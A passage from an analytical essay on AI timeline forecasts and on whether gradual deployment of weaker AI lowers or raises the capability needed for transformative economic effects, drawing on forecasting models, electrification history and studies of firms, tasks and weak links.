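An uplift of 20x therefore requires AI to do only 95% of the work. If the other 5% is essential, a company that fired its engineers couldn't ship anything. The forecasters deal with this in their full model by assuming that the share of coding AI can do follows an S-shaped curve that levels off above 100%, so the curve must cross 100% at some finite capability, which is where AC arrives. They think it unrealistic that people would always remain better at some important coding tasks. That seems right, but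 without the assumption that the curve passes 100%, the trend in how much AI helps engineers would not give a date when AI could replace them.

Uplift has the same problem as the firing test, because it is a ratio to what people can do without AI. If programmers lose a fifth of that ability while their output with AI stays the same, an uplift of 8x becomes 10x with no improvement in the AI. The trend would then reach 20x a little early. Researchers can avoid this by comparing AI systems with each other. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) does so in a pilot where every participant used one of two models. However, the result is no longer an uplift over unaided work.

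In the third method, forecasters fit a curve relating AI capability to the leading AI developer's annual revenue, then guess what that revenue will be when AC arrives. So far revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a combined measure of AI performance. Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that revenue also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company uses to serve customers instead of doing research. It also depends on how quickly customers adopt AI. If hospitals and banks adopted it slowly, a developer could reach AC with much lower revenue. The revenue that corresponds to AC therefore depends on the path, even though AC itself, as formally defined, does not.

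All three methods gave similar dates for AC, which Kokotajlo said made him somewhat more confident. The forecasters had tried not to look at the results while choosing their parameters, although Lifland had seen the output of the simple uplift model before setting his uplift values. The agreement mainly eases a worry about time horizons, since it suggests that the date doesn't depend entirely on guessing the right horizon.

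### METR's simpler model

Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, objected to how much the original model depended on time horizons. He found that changing the parameter for how quickly the doublings speed up could move the predicted date of AC from 2028 to 2049. In February 2026 he published an alternative with eight parameters instead of 33 and no time horizon, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032*.

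Kwa forecasts the share of AI research and development that AI can do. If X is effective compute and E is the amount at which AI can do half of this work, then

share = 1 / (1 + (E / X)^v)

where v sets how quickly extra compute turns into extra automation. Kwa puts 1/v between 1.5 and 4.2. Going from 50% to 99% therefore takes 99^(1/v) times as much effective compute, or somewhere between 1,000 and 240 million times as much. At the growth rates he assumes for 2026, about 13-fold a year, that would take between three and seven and a half years. His median date for 99% is late 2032.

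His curve approaches 100% without reaching it, so AC never arrives. He considers the AI Futures Project's ceiling of 105% somewhat arbitrary, and he chose his own limit and several other assumptions to be conservative. Even so, by 2035 most of his simulations show 300 to 3,000 times as much research output, which he calls "clearly transformative AI". If he is right, AI can transform the world while people still do a small part of the work.

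Kwa holds E constant, so his requirement is as fixed as the AI Futures Project's. But in his model, lost skills have the opposite effect from the one they have in the firing test. People do the last few percent of the work and limit the pace of everything else. If they became a fifth slower at it, the labor going into research would fall by a fifth. Research output would fall by about 8% at most, because Kwa gives labor no more than about a third of the weight in producing research and gives the rest to computing power. Whether weaker human skills bring a milestone closer or push it away therefore depends on whether the milestone compares AI with people or measures what they produce together.

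Kwa couldn't test the model on the past, since AI did very little of this work before 2025.

### The forecasts of November 2026

In November the AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates much earlier. METR had estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, mostly because of AI. Lifland and colleagues calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress 1.7-fold. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive of the group, had implied less than a 4% chance of a speedup that large by November. All six forecasters now think SAR will probably arrive in 2027, and they put the chance of TED-AI before 2028 at 35% to 65%.

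They arrived at this partly by keeping only simulations that matched METR's estimate, which gave a median SAR date of February 2027. Simpler extrapolations gave dates from July 2027 to mid-2028. They could not tell which of the model's assumptions had been wrong. A fixed requirement should make mistakes easier to trace, as it did when Crox updated Davidson's model, but in a model with dozens of parameters, several corrections can explain the same unexpected result.

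The capability required for a given speedup may have fallen, because a company that reorganizes its work around AI gets more out of the same system. The uplift method can't detect this, since it treats growth in uplift as a sign of growing capability. A company that was only learning to use its AI better would therefore appear to be approaching AC.

The economist Karthik Tadepalli doubts the last step of the forecast. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* (2026), he argues that METR's findings concern AI that does AI research and don't show whether such an AI could quickly go on to do everyone else's work. That may require data from other fields, which takes time to collect. Mowshowitz thinks the November dates are somewhat too early and puts the chance of SAR in 2027 below 50%, though not far below.

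All the current dates assume that progress is as fast as is technically feasible, with no government or company deliberately slowing it down. The forecasters made this condition explicit only in August. Until then, their supplementary notes had implied that the forecasts allowed for deliberate slowdowns, but the forecasters hadn't thought much about the question, and some were assuming there would be none. The condition keeps society's reaction to earlier AI out of the forecast, much as "present day" keeps out changes in jobs and skills. The forecasters want that reaction. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), a response to an essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, Lifland called for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible. If governments agreed to one because existing AI had alarmed them, AC would arrive later than the model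 predicts, but the capability needed to qualify as AC would be the same.

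## The case that gradual deployment lowers the threshold

The AI Futures Project gives its imagined AI three months to prepare and the resources of a large technology company. Most firms take far longer than that to change how they work. People who think gradual deployment lowers the threshold argue that weak AI gets firms to make these changes early, so the world is ready when a strong model arrives.

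An insurance company might buy a weak model to summarize claims. The summaries are poor until the company moves its records from paper files and old databases into one system. It then writes down rules that experienced clerks kept in their heads, and its programmers build software that lets a model look up a policy or propose a payment. Staff learn which claims the model gets wrong, managers begin to let small payments through unchecked, and the regulator decides what records the company must keep. When a much better model comes out, it can settle most claims within weeks. A rival that ignored AI until then can buy the same model, but its records are still on paper and nobody there knows when to trust the output. Both companies have a model of capability c, but it has a much larger effect at the first. If the whole economy works this way, T(w₁), the threshold in a world that deployed weak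 AI, is lower than T(w₂), the threshold in a world that didn't.

### Electric motors in factories built for steam

The standard historical example is electric power. In 1990 the economic historian Paul David compared the computer with the dynamo, a machine that generates electricity, to explain why computers had done so little for measured productivity. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes what factories had to change. In a steam-powered factory, one engine turned metal shafts that ran along the ceiling of each floor, and leather belts carried the motion down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts, even if the work required a different order. All the shafts turned all day, even if only a few machines were running, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

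Manufacturers probably first used electric motors to drive machinery in 1883, and for years they just replaced the steam engine with a motor. In 1895, one motor at a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, drove 1,200 looms through the old system of shafts. Later, owners split the machines into groups, each with a short shaft and its own motor. Once every machine had its own motor, an arrangement called unit drive, owners could remove the shafts, put up lighter single-story buildings and place the machines in the order of the work.

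The shift from steam to electric power in American factories took more than 40 years. Steam engines provided about 80% of the power for driving machinery in 1900, and electric motors provided 78% in 1929. Most of the productivity gains came at the end. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) found that American manufacturing output, relative to the labor and capital that went into it, grew less than 1% a year for about three decades and then more than 5% a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth sped up in 13 of 14 major branches of manufacturing.

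They blame much of the delay on old factories that still worked too well to be worth replacing. Regulation also played a part, since utilities built regional networks only after political changes let them largely escape control by town governments, and power became much cheaper. A motor that saved a little coal in a mill designed around shafts could raise the output of the whole plant if the plant was designed for motors.

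The dynamo is an imperfect test of path dependence because other things also changed. Power stations improved, and mass immigration from Europe ended. Industrial wages rose 50 to 70% relative to other prices in a decade, which gave employers more reason to save labor. David and Wright think electrification and the new labor market together caused the productivity surge. They also warn against using the dynamo to predict the effects of computers, although American firms in the late 1980s had computerized about as far as factories had electrified around 1900.

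### The productivity J-curve

Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, turned this history into a model. A firm that adopts a major new technology also has to train people, redesign its processes and write software. These are investments, but official statistics mostly record the wages and leave out the asset that the wages paid for. Measured productivity therefore looks too low while firms are investing and too high later, when the hidden assets start to pay off. For one kind of equipment, the error is

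true growth − measured growth = (λ/z − 1) × (zI/Y) × (g_I − g_K)

Here z is the price of a unit of equipment and λ is its value once the firm has installed it and made the accompanying changes. The second term, zI/Y, is spending on the equipment as a share of output. The last term is the growth rate of investment in the equipment minus the growth rate of the capital stock. Suppose each dollar of AI equipment is worth five dollars once installed, firms spend 1% of output on it, and investment grows 30% a year while the stock grows 10%. True productivity then grows 4 × 0.01 × 0.2 = 0.8 percentage points a year faster than the statistics show. If investment levels off while the stock keeps growing 10%, the statistics overstate productivity growth by 0.4 points a year.

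The intangible assets that official figures miss can be large. An earlier study found that investors valued each dollar of computer capital at up to $11.80, though with a wide margin of error. In the 2021 version of their paper, Brynjolfsson and colleagues calculated that American productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% above the official figure after counting the intangible assets tied to hardware and software. They found that AI's share of the effect was still small but growing.

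The J-curve is mainly a model of measurement, though it is often cited as evidence that AI's effects will come late. Measuring a gain that already existed doesn't lower the threshold. Accumulated training, software and redesigned processes could lower it if firms can also use them with the next model. Clean records and experienced managers will probably remain useful, but workarounds for one model's mistakes probably won't.

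*The Rise of Industrial AI in America* (McElheran, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used Census Bureau surveys to study American manufacturing plants and found early productivity losses from AI that makes predictions and recommendations. Plants one standard deviation higher on the paper's index of AI use were 1.33% less productive. For plants on the margin of adopting, the estimated loss was about 44%, using a method designed to isolate cause and effect. Early adopters that survived grew faster afterward. Among younger plants, one standard deviation more AI use was associated with about 2% more growth in labor productivity from 2017 to 2021.

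Older plants did worst, and about half of their loss came from dropping management practices that had worked well. Deploying weak AI can therefore leave a firm less ready for strong AI, at least for a while. Reorganization lowers the threshold only if firms do it reasonably well.

### What people and AI can do together

Reorganized firms can also divide work between people and AI, which might speed up growth or research before any AI can work alone. By Amdahl's law, a laboratory where AI did 80% of the work could finish its projects up to five times as fast, even if the AI couldn't complete one by itself. When METR estimated that Anthropic's progress had doubled in speed, Anthropic still needed its researchers.

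Fivefold is an upper limit, because it assumes that handing work over takes no time or effort and that people know which results to trust. Experiments suggest that they often don't. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people working with AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone but 0.23 worse than whichever of the two did better alone. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. With the same setup for classifying pictures of birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at judging when to overrule it.

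Whether the team beats the AI matters only if the AI could do the job alone. Otherwise, the alternative is people without AI, and the teams beat them comfortably. Vaccaro and colleagues also included only tasks that the person and the AI could each attempt alone, which excludes the tasks that matter most for this argument. Almost none of the experiments reorganized the work, much as the mill in Taftville used a new motor to turn its old shafts. In more than 95% of the systems, a person looked at the AI's advice and then made the decision. Only three experiments gave people and AI separate parts of the task. Their average gain over the better of the person or the AI alone was 0.22 standard deviations, which was too uncertain to distinguish from zero.

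Most of the AI in these studies also predates today's leading models, according to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026). In newer studies, people have less to add when AI can attempt the whole task. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), combining the judgments of people and AI improved on AI alone by only 0.4 percentage points. People were right where the AI was wrong on 8.9% of the items, so even a perfect rule for choosing between them would have added at most 8.9 points.

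Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected 35,613 judgments from 416 people on tasks related to overseeing AI. People and AI made different mistakes, which suggested considerable room for improvement from combining their judgments, but the researchers' methods of doing so added little on average. People with AI assistance corrected fewer of the AI's errors, even where their overall accuracy rose.

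Medicine has produced better results. According to the Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses*, a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses found that mixed groups of doctors and AI models were more accurate than either alone, because the doctors' errors and the models' errors tended to cancel out. But *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* describes a study in which radiologists did no better on average with AI predictions, because they gave the predictions too little weight. Experience with weak AI might teach doctors how much to trust it, though that knowledge would go out of date as models improved.

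However, teams of people and AI can lower the threshold only while AI does large parts of a job and people have to do the rest. Once AI can do the whole job well, people who check its decisions may make the results worse.

### The same models in different firms

The strongest evidence would come from firms that have the same AI but organize their work differently. *Mapping AI into Production* (Hyunjin Kim, Dahyeon Kim and Rembrand Koning, 2026) came close to this with a ten-week trial of 515 fast-growing startups. All the startups got access to leading models, credits to pay for them and technical training. A randomly chosen group also learned how other companies had reorganized their production around AI. According to Buteau's summary of the trial, *AI adoption fails when firms cannot map it to work*, this group of 255 attended hour-long weekly workshops, while the other 260 spent the hour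 on general lessons about entrepreneurship.

| Outcome | Firms shown how others had reorganized, compared with the rest |
|---|---|
| Uses found for AI | 44% more |
| Tasks completed | 12% more |
| Chance of winning paying customers | 18% higher |
| Revenue | 1.9 times as high |
| Outside capital sought | 39.5% lower |
| Demand for labor | No change |

Random assignment rules out the possibility that better firms chose to reorganize. If the result holds more widely, the state of the firm matters a great deal even when the model is the same. But the largest revenue gains went to the top tenth of firms, and the sums were small. One success story in *Everyone Has AI. Which Firms are Going to Win?*, from the Digital Data Design Institute at Harvard, is a startup that went from nothing to $40,000 in revenue. Some of the new customers may also have come from competitors, in which case the economy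 gained less than the startups did. Young startups also have little to reorganize, so a large bank might respond differently.

The trial does not measure a threshold either. That would also require knowing how much a better model raises revenue when the firm stays the same. If each new generation of models multiplied revenue by 1.5, a 1.9-fold gain from reorganizing would equal about 1.6 generations of progress (ln 1.9 / ln 1.5). If each generation multiplied revenue by four, the same gain would equal less than half a generation.

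Larger studies cover more typical firms but are worse at separating cause from effect. In *Canaries in the Gold Mine*, Babina, He and Jiang (2026) found that firms investing in AI had faster productivity growth in recent years but not over the previous decade. They trace the gains to organization capital, a firm's lasting knowledge of how to produce efficiently. This fits the idea that preparation raises productivity later, but AI models also improved enormously over the same period.

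The same problem affects *How Organizations Use AI* (Chatterji, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's study of its own business customers. Firms that had adopted ChatGPT Enterprise by June 2025 increased the text they generated with it about fourfold between then and March 2026. They may have been learning where to use it, or the newer models may have been more useful. The American public companies that adopted it were also larger and had spent more on research and administration than those that hadn't. *AI Innovation and Firm Performance in the Medical Device Industry* (2026) cites French evidence that AI users are more productive largely because more productive firms are more likely to adopt AI, though firms that develop their own AI are an exception.

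Some of the preparation happens outside any single firm. *Artificial Intelligence, Domain AI Readiness, and Firm Productivity* (2025) argues that a firm's gains from AI depend on how far its whole field has adapted to it. Online retailers, for example, needed years of data before AI could make good recommendations. Firms may also learn from each other. *AI Spillover is Different* (2025) found that firms gained more from other firms' AI when those other firms had few layers of management, although the effect was small.

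Most large companies are at an early stage of integrating AI. *From the firm- to the application-level* (2026), a review of research on AI in organizations, cites a study of S&P 500 firms between 2016 and 2025 in which 11% had integrated AI deeply into their business processes. If reorganization lowers the threshold, most of the reduction probably hasn't happened yet.

### Does adaptation change only the timing?

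One objection is that preparation brings a model's effects sooner without changing how capable the model has to be. An unprepared insurance company could buy the strong model, spend five years sorting out its records and end up where its rival already is.

Whether this works depends on whether the effect has a deadline. As a made-up example, suppose three models, each more capable than the last, would take the following times to transform the economy if no better model appeared.

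| Model | Unprepared world | Prepared world |
|---|---|---|
| A | 12 years | 4 years |
| B | 6 years | 2 years |
| C | 2 years | 1 year |

With no deadline, model A is enough in both worlds, so the threshold doesn't depend on the path. If the transformation has to come within two years, the unprepared world needs C and the prepared one only B. The two standard definitions of TAI differ on whether there is a deadline. Karnofsky's short definition, an AI that precipitates a transition, has none, while Cotra's describes a model that doubles the economy within a couple of years. The objection therefore holds under Karnofsky's definition but not under Cotra's.

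Electrification offers some evidence that latecomers catch up. Britain built large regional power networks later than the United States, but by the end of the 1930s its factories were about as electrified as American ones. David and Wright explain that a follower can copy a mature technology without repeating the pioneer's mistakes. This supports the view that only the timing changes.

British productivity, however, didn't catch up. In manufacturing it grew 1.9% a year from 1924 to 1937, up from 0.6% before the First World War but far below the American rate of more than 5% in the 1920s. David and Wright suggest that American high schools produced workers who adapted easily to the new factories, while Britain let its apprenticeships decline without replacing them. If they are right, the same technology had lastingly different effects in the two countries because they trained their workers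 differently. But Britain also lost export markets and had an overvalued currency in the 1920s, so training can't be the whole explanation.

Britain could also copy the United States. If nobody had deployed weak AI, every country would have to work out for itself how to reorganize, and the delay would probably be longer than any gap between countries that we can observe.

### Could a capable AI do the reorganizing itself?

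A second objection is that preparation won't matter because a strong AI could do the preparation itself. It could sort the insurer's records, write down the clerks' rules and build the software in a few days. The startup trial lends this some support. The firms that did better had learned where AI could be useful by spending an hour a week on case studies, and a capable model could give the same advice to anyone who asked.

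An industry could also change without its existing companies reorganizing, if new firms replaced them. The working paper *AI-Native Firms* finds that startups built around AI were 25% smaller and had fewer managers than others of the same age and industry, but investors valued them about as highly. If such firms can take over an industry, it matters less that the existing companies are unprepared.

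But an AI that has to reorganize a company before it can be useful needs more abilities than one that only has to do the company's work. It needs to understand how the company operates, find out what its staff know and persuade people to change. If these abilities are harder to build than the ones the work requires, the threshold is higher in the unprepared world, and so depends on the path. If any AI good enough to do the work would have them anyway, the difference disappears. Cotra's virtual human, which can do whatever a good remote worker can, would presumably have them, but a system that is excellent at research and poor at running projects might not.

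Some of the preparation depends on time rather than intelligence. In 1926, Parliament created a board to build Britain's national power grid. Engineers already knew how to build one, but most of it went up between 1929 and 1933. Regulators may want ten years of records on how an AI's patients fared before they let it treat people alone, and a more capable model can't shorten that wait unless it persuades them to accept other evidence. Physical capital also takes time to build, so a world that had already used weaker AI to build more machines would have a head start.

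## The case that gradual deployment raises the threshold

When an insurance company's model starts to settle small claims, some of the clerks who used to settle them stay to investigate fraud that the model misses, audit its decisions, or visit customers after floods. Large payments wait for a clerk's approval because the regulator wants a person's signature. Years later, the company buys a much better model that can do every job its staff had before the first model arrived, but the new model still can't run the company because the jobs have changed.

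People who think gradual deployment raises the threshold expect weak AI to push people across the economy into new work that it does badly. The work people still do would then limit how much everything else can produce. Proponents also expect institutions to write rules that keep people involved as AI spreads. If these effects are large, T(w₁), the threshold in the world that deployed weak AI, is higher than T(w₂).

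### New tasks for people

Economists study automation with task models, which treat production as a list of tasks and assume that firms give each one to a person or a machine, whichever is cheaper. A task can pass from people to machines quickly. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T replaced telephone operators with mechanical switches one city at a time. Within a decade of the change, a city had 50 to 80% fewer local operators, as Autor, Chin and colleagues recount in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (2026).

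If automation only displaced people from old tasks, they would be left with fewer and fewer kinds of work. Instead, they have moved into medicine, software and entertainment. The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo attribute this to a second force, the creation of new tasks that need human skills, which brings people back into work.

In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) measured the second force using the Census Bureau's index of about 35,000 job titles, which the bureau uses to classify what people write on its forms. The bureau adds a title once enough people report it. It added "airplane designer" in 1950 and "cybersecurity analyst" in 2018. The researchers compared successive editions of the index and estimated that about 60% of Americans working in 2018 had job titles added since 1940.

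That figure is probably too high. The researchers knew how many titles in each occupation were new but not how many people held them, so they assumed that workers were spread evenly across titles. For the 2026 study, they read what workers had written. They found that 18.3% of workers in 2011–2023 held titles introduced since 1970, compared with about a third under the older method. Many of these titles are also new specialties within old trades, such as electricians who install solar panels. Few people change occupation as completely as the Wright brothers, who told the census they were bicycle merchants in 1900 and airplane inventors at the next count.

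New tasks raise the threshold only if deploying AI creates them. The 2024 study compared job descriptions with the text of American patents to separate inventions that improve what workers produce from inventions that do the work for them. New job titles appeared where the first kind was common, while the second kind didn't lead to new titles. A weak model that only settles claims more cheaply would therefore create few new human tasks, but one that lets insurers offer a new service might create many. The Hamilton Project's *Building pro-worker AI* (2026) argues that AI could be either kind of invention.

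New work also follows demand. Competition from Chinese imports slowed its growth, and according to NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026), government-financed factories sped it up during the Second World War. Much of the list's growth would therefore also happen in w₂, where nobody deployed AI.

### Weak links, worked through

Nail salons and drama therapy are also new work, but a strong AI could transform the economy without doing either. New tasks matter more if the rest of the economy can't do without them. Economists call such tasks weak links because they limit total output however productive everything else becomes. Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones applied this idea to AI. According to *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026), they found that AI could in principle cause explosive growth, but that the sectors that are hardest to improve keep growth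 bounded.

The standard formula combines the output Xᵢ of each task, weighted by the task's importance aᵢ, into total output Y:

Y = (Σ aᵢ Xᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task makes up for less of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential. At σ = 0.5 the formula becomes

1/Y = Σ aᵢ/Xᵢ

Suppose people do every task, each Xᵢ is 1, and the weights add up to 1, so Y is also 1. Then an AI does 90% of the tasks for free and without limit. Those terms drop to zero, which leaves 1/Y = 0.1, so output rises tenfold. This is Amdahl's law applied to a whole economy.

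Now suppose weaker AI came first and led to new tasks that only people can do, which grew to a sixth of the economy. The strong AI still does 90% of the old tasks, but the old tasks are only five-sixths of the economy, so it does 75% of the total. Then 1/Y = 0.25, and output rises fourfold.

Both results assume that displaced workers don't move to other tasks and produce nothing. If they move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, the whole workforce concentrates on a tenth of the tasks in the first case and a quarter in the second. Each remaining task then gets ten or four times as much labor, and output rises 100-fold or 16-fold, respectively.

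| When the strong AI arrives | Gain if it does 90% of the old tasks | Share of the old tasks it must do for a tenfold gain |
|---|---|---|
| No new tasks, workers stay put | 10x | 90% |
| New tasks, workers stay put | 4x | More than all of them |
| No new tasks, workers move | 100x | 68% |
| New tasks, workers move | 16x | 82% |

In the second row, an AI that did every old task would raise output only sixfold. To reach tenfold, it would also have to do 40% of the new tasks. When workers move, a less capable AI can raise output tenfold, but the new tasks still increase the share of old tasks it must do from 68% to 82%.

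Gradual deployment lowers the threshold instead if it gives people time to move to new work that a sudden arrival would not. If AI arrives suddenly and leaves workers stranded, it must do 90% of the old tasks to be transformative. If it arrives gradually, creates new tasks and lets people retrain, it must do 82%. Autor and colleagues found that new work goes disproportionately to people under 30, the highly educated and city dwellers. The clerks who lose their jobs may not get the new ones, so assuming full mobility is optimistic.

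A sixth of the economy is also a lot of new work. The 2026 study found that slightly more than a sixth of workers had job titles introduced in the previous five decades, and only a third of those workers, or 6% of the workforce, had titles linked to new technology. At that pace, a decade of deployment would add tasks for about 1.2% of workers, which would reduce the tenfold gain only to about ninefold. The true effect is probably larger, because census titles miss new tasks inside old jobs, such as a lawyer checking an AI's draft. But if strong AI is only a few years away, new tasks would have to appear much faster than they ever have to raise the threshold much.

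### Evidence that weak links matter

The size of these gains depends heavily on σ. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, set it at 0.3, which would reduce the tenfold gain to 2.7-fold and the fourfold gain to 1.8-fold. If σ is below 1, a task that becomes abundant should earn a smaller share of income, and they point to computers as an example. A chip now holds about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that pays for computers fell from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%.

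They also asked ChatGPT's research tool to estimate which long-standing business tasks machines had taken over, and when. By this rough measure, machines did 33% of the tasks in 1950 and 81% in 2023, which means they took over almost three quarters of what people still did in 1950. Yet growth did not accelerate, and capital's share of income rose only from 35% to 42%. An economy can therefore automate most of a fixed list of tasks without being transformed, at least when the automation takes 70 years.

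In their calculations, unlimited free software would raise American output by at most 2%. Automating all cognitive work, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by 18% if displaced workers did not move to other jobs. If those workers did move and doubled the labor available for other jobs, while the stock of machines stayed the same, the formula gives an increase of about 48%.

Jones and Tonetti then let automation speed up research, which in turn speeds up automation. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as computers have, growth passes 6% by 2030 and approaches 10% by 2040. Income then becomes infinite before 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people. If some do, growth eventually falls to the rate at which people get better at those tasks, which Jones and Tonetti guess is 0.5%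 a year.

*Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) traces most of the disagreement between the two groups to how seriously economists take weak links. Bayesian Investor's blog post *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) responds to a version of the paper whose fastest scenario reaches 13% growth by 2040. The post predicts at least 30%, close to the 32% in Cotra's definition of TAI, mainly on the grounds that automation will come sooner than Jones expects. *Bridging Distant Ideas* also describes a 2026 model in which growth can explode despite bottlenecks if automation spreads across tasks fast enough. Both objections accept that weak links slow growth while they last, but they dispute how long AI will take to remove them.

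### Licenses, liability and signatures

Some tasks remain human because an institution requires it. In *AI as Normal Technology* (April 2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet and argue that it will transform society slowly. They distinguish methods, such as language models, from products, such as AI code editors, and from the adoption of those products. In safety-critical fields, they argue, adoption lags decades behind what the technology can do because institutions, organizations and regulators slow it down. In a talk on the paper, Narayanan adds that testing a model doesn't show whether products built on it are useful.

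Many of these limits, such as licensing laws for doctors, are older than AI and exist on every path. A limit makes the threshold path-dependent only when people add it in response to earlier AI. The European Union's AI Act, for example, requires that people be able to oversee AI in high-risk uses such as hiring. Legislators added the Act's rules for general-purpose models after the first draft, as chatbots spread.

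Suppose a weak model misreads some scans, so the hospital makes a radiologist sign every report. The radiologist needs ten minutes to read a scan alone and two minutes to check the model's reading. Even if a later model never makes a mistake, the rule still limits the radiologist to five times as many scans as before. If the hospital had bought the later model first, it might never have introduced the rule. Jones and Tonetti note that adding tasks can easily lower output when every task is essential, which is one reason they leave new tasks out of their model. A firm has no reason to add such a task voluntarily, but a regulator or an insurer can force it to.

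Weak links also give institutions a reason to write rules. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Charles Jones (2026) points out that weak links slow the benefits of AI but may speed up the risks, since an attacker needs to break only one. An AI that excels only at software engineering might add little to growth, yet a criminal could use it to break into the financial system. Serious harm may thus require less capability than rapid growth, and the harm could come first and lead to rules that delay the growth.

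Early deployment can also loosen rules, since a regulator may drop the signature requirement after seeing a weak model's good record. Whether rules raise or lower the threshold therefore depends partly on whether the first systems fail in public.

Narayanan and Kapoor don't argue that deployment raises the threshold. In a follow-up essay, *AGI is not a milestone*, they deny that any capability threshold will lead to sudden impacts, which puts them closer to Ord. A critic replies in *AI is not normal technology* that AI's effects may well arrive gradually at first, but that this doesn't make AI a normal technology. That is fair, because both sides would expect a slow start, so observing one wouldn't show which side is right.

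### An AI that can do the new tasks too

The case for a rising threshold assumes that strong AI leaves some essential work to people. An AI as general as Cotra's virtual human could also do the new tasks, so adding more of them would not keep people essential. Restrepo, who helped develop the theory of new tasks, makes this argument most fully in *We Won't be Missed* (2025).

He defines AGI as knowing how to do every kind of valuable work with computing power. Each kind of work ω takes α(ω) units of computing power, and AGI has arrived when α(ω) is finite for all of them. He also assumes that the supply of computing power grows without limit. He divides work into bottleneck and supplementary work. Bottleneck work, such as producing energy or advancing science, must expand for the economy to keep growing. Supplementary work, such as crafts or hospitality, can stay the same size while everything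 else grows.

Restrepo proves that computers eventually take on all the bottleneck work. Suppose people kept one bottleneck task to themselves. As computing power grew, every other task would expand while this one stayed the same size, so its value would rise until it paid to use computers for it as well. From then on,

output = A × (computing power + human labor measured in computing power)

where A is a constant. People and machines used to depend on each other, and now their contributions simply add up. If the computers can do the work of 900 people in an economy with 100 workers, people produce a tenth of the output. If computing power then grows tenfold, they produce about 1%.

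A new task makes no difference in this economy, because computers can do it at some finite cost. As in Davidson's email example, the task may require more chips but not a more capable model. That is a strong reason to think new tasks can't raise the threshold for an AI that is already fully general.

But Thompson, Lashkari and Maghzian (2025), in their *Discussion* of the chapter, say its predictions describe a world with AGI and abundant computing power, and that world may take time to arrive. Restrepo cites estimates that the world's computers perform about 10²¹ operations a second and a human brain 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸, so all the computers together match between 1,000 and 100,000 brains. The figure for computers dates from 2023 and the stock has grown a great deal since, but matching eight billion brains would take roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁸ operations a second. Unless AI does the same work with far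 fewer operations than a brain, people would remain useful for some time after AI could in principle replace them. Restrepo expects that when computing power is scarce, firms will first automate the tasks of each worker that need the least of it, so people would keep doing the tasks that need the most for longest.

In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) rank tasks by complexity and assume that simpler tasks are automated first. If there is no limit to how complex tasks can be, and enough of the economy's work is very complex, people always have enough to do and wages can rise forever. If the complexity of what people can do has a limit and AI reaches it, Korinek and Suh find that wages collapse. Wages might fall even earlier if automation outpaces investment in machines.

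The second case seems more likely, because a human brain is finite and people can't move to tasks that are too complex for them. But a threshold such as a tenfold gain in output doesn't depend on which case is right. In the worked example, AI that did 68% of the tasks was enough, and it could reach that share even if the list of tasks never ended.

### How long new tasks favor people

So the threshold rises for AI that is powerful but not yet general, and how much it rises depends on how long people keep an advantage in new work. In the past they have kept it for decades. *The Skill Premium in Times of Rapid Technological Change* (Hassan, Kalyani and Restrepo, 2026) traces thousands of technologies through patents and job advertisements. According to the NBER summary, 57% of the jobs tied to a new technology require a college degree, falling to 34% after 80 years. A technology's effect on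 the job market peaks after about 35 years.

The pay premium for new kinds of work shows a similar decline. In 2011–2023, workers whose job titles dated from 2000–2018 earned about 4.7% more than comparable workers in jobs that existed by 1970. The premium was 1.6% for titles from the 1980s and 1990s, and slightly negative for titles from the 1970s. "The scarcity value erodes," Autor says in MIT's *Technology usually creates jobs for young, skilled workers*, because the expertise becomes common knowledge.

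These studies measure how quickly other people learn a new skill, which is weak evidence of how quickly AI will. AI might lag at first, because a new task has few examples to train on. But once people write down how to do the task, AI can learn from what they wrote, perhaps within months. If it can also learn on the job the way a person does, the delay might disappear.

Recent job advertisements suggest the new work is in areas where AI is improving quickly. Koll, Li and Tavares (2026), in *New Skills, Higher Pay?*, examined more than 53 million American job postings from 2010 to 2024. Postings that asked for at least one new skill offered 2 to 4% higher pay than similar vacancies at the same firm. But the new skills, including those related to AI, were mostly in computing and analysis, and few were in routine work. People may not keep an advantage in computing for long, now that AI writes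 most of the code at leading AI companies.

Occupations exposed to AI are also changing. After ChatGPT's release, job postings fell 13% in occupations with many structured, repetitive tasks, while employers' demand for analytical, technical and creative work grew 20%. Postings for the jobs most open to automation also listed about 7% fewer skills, which suggests that those jobs are narrowing. Task models predict this pattern when automation displaces people from some tasks and raises the value of others. But the comparison is between postings before and after a single date, and other things in the economy were changing too. It also can't show whether people will keep doing the growing jobs as models improve.

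### Work that stays human by preference or law

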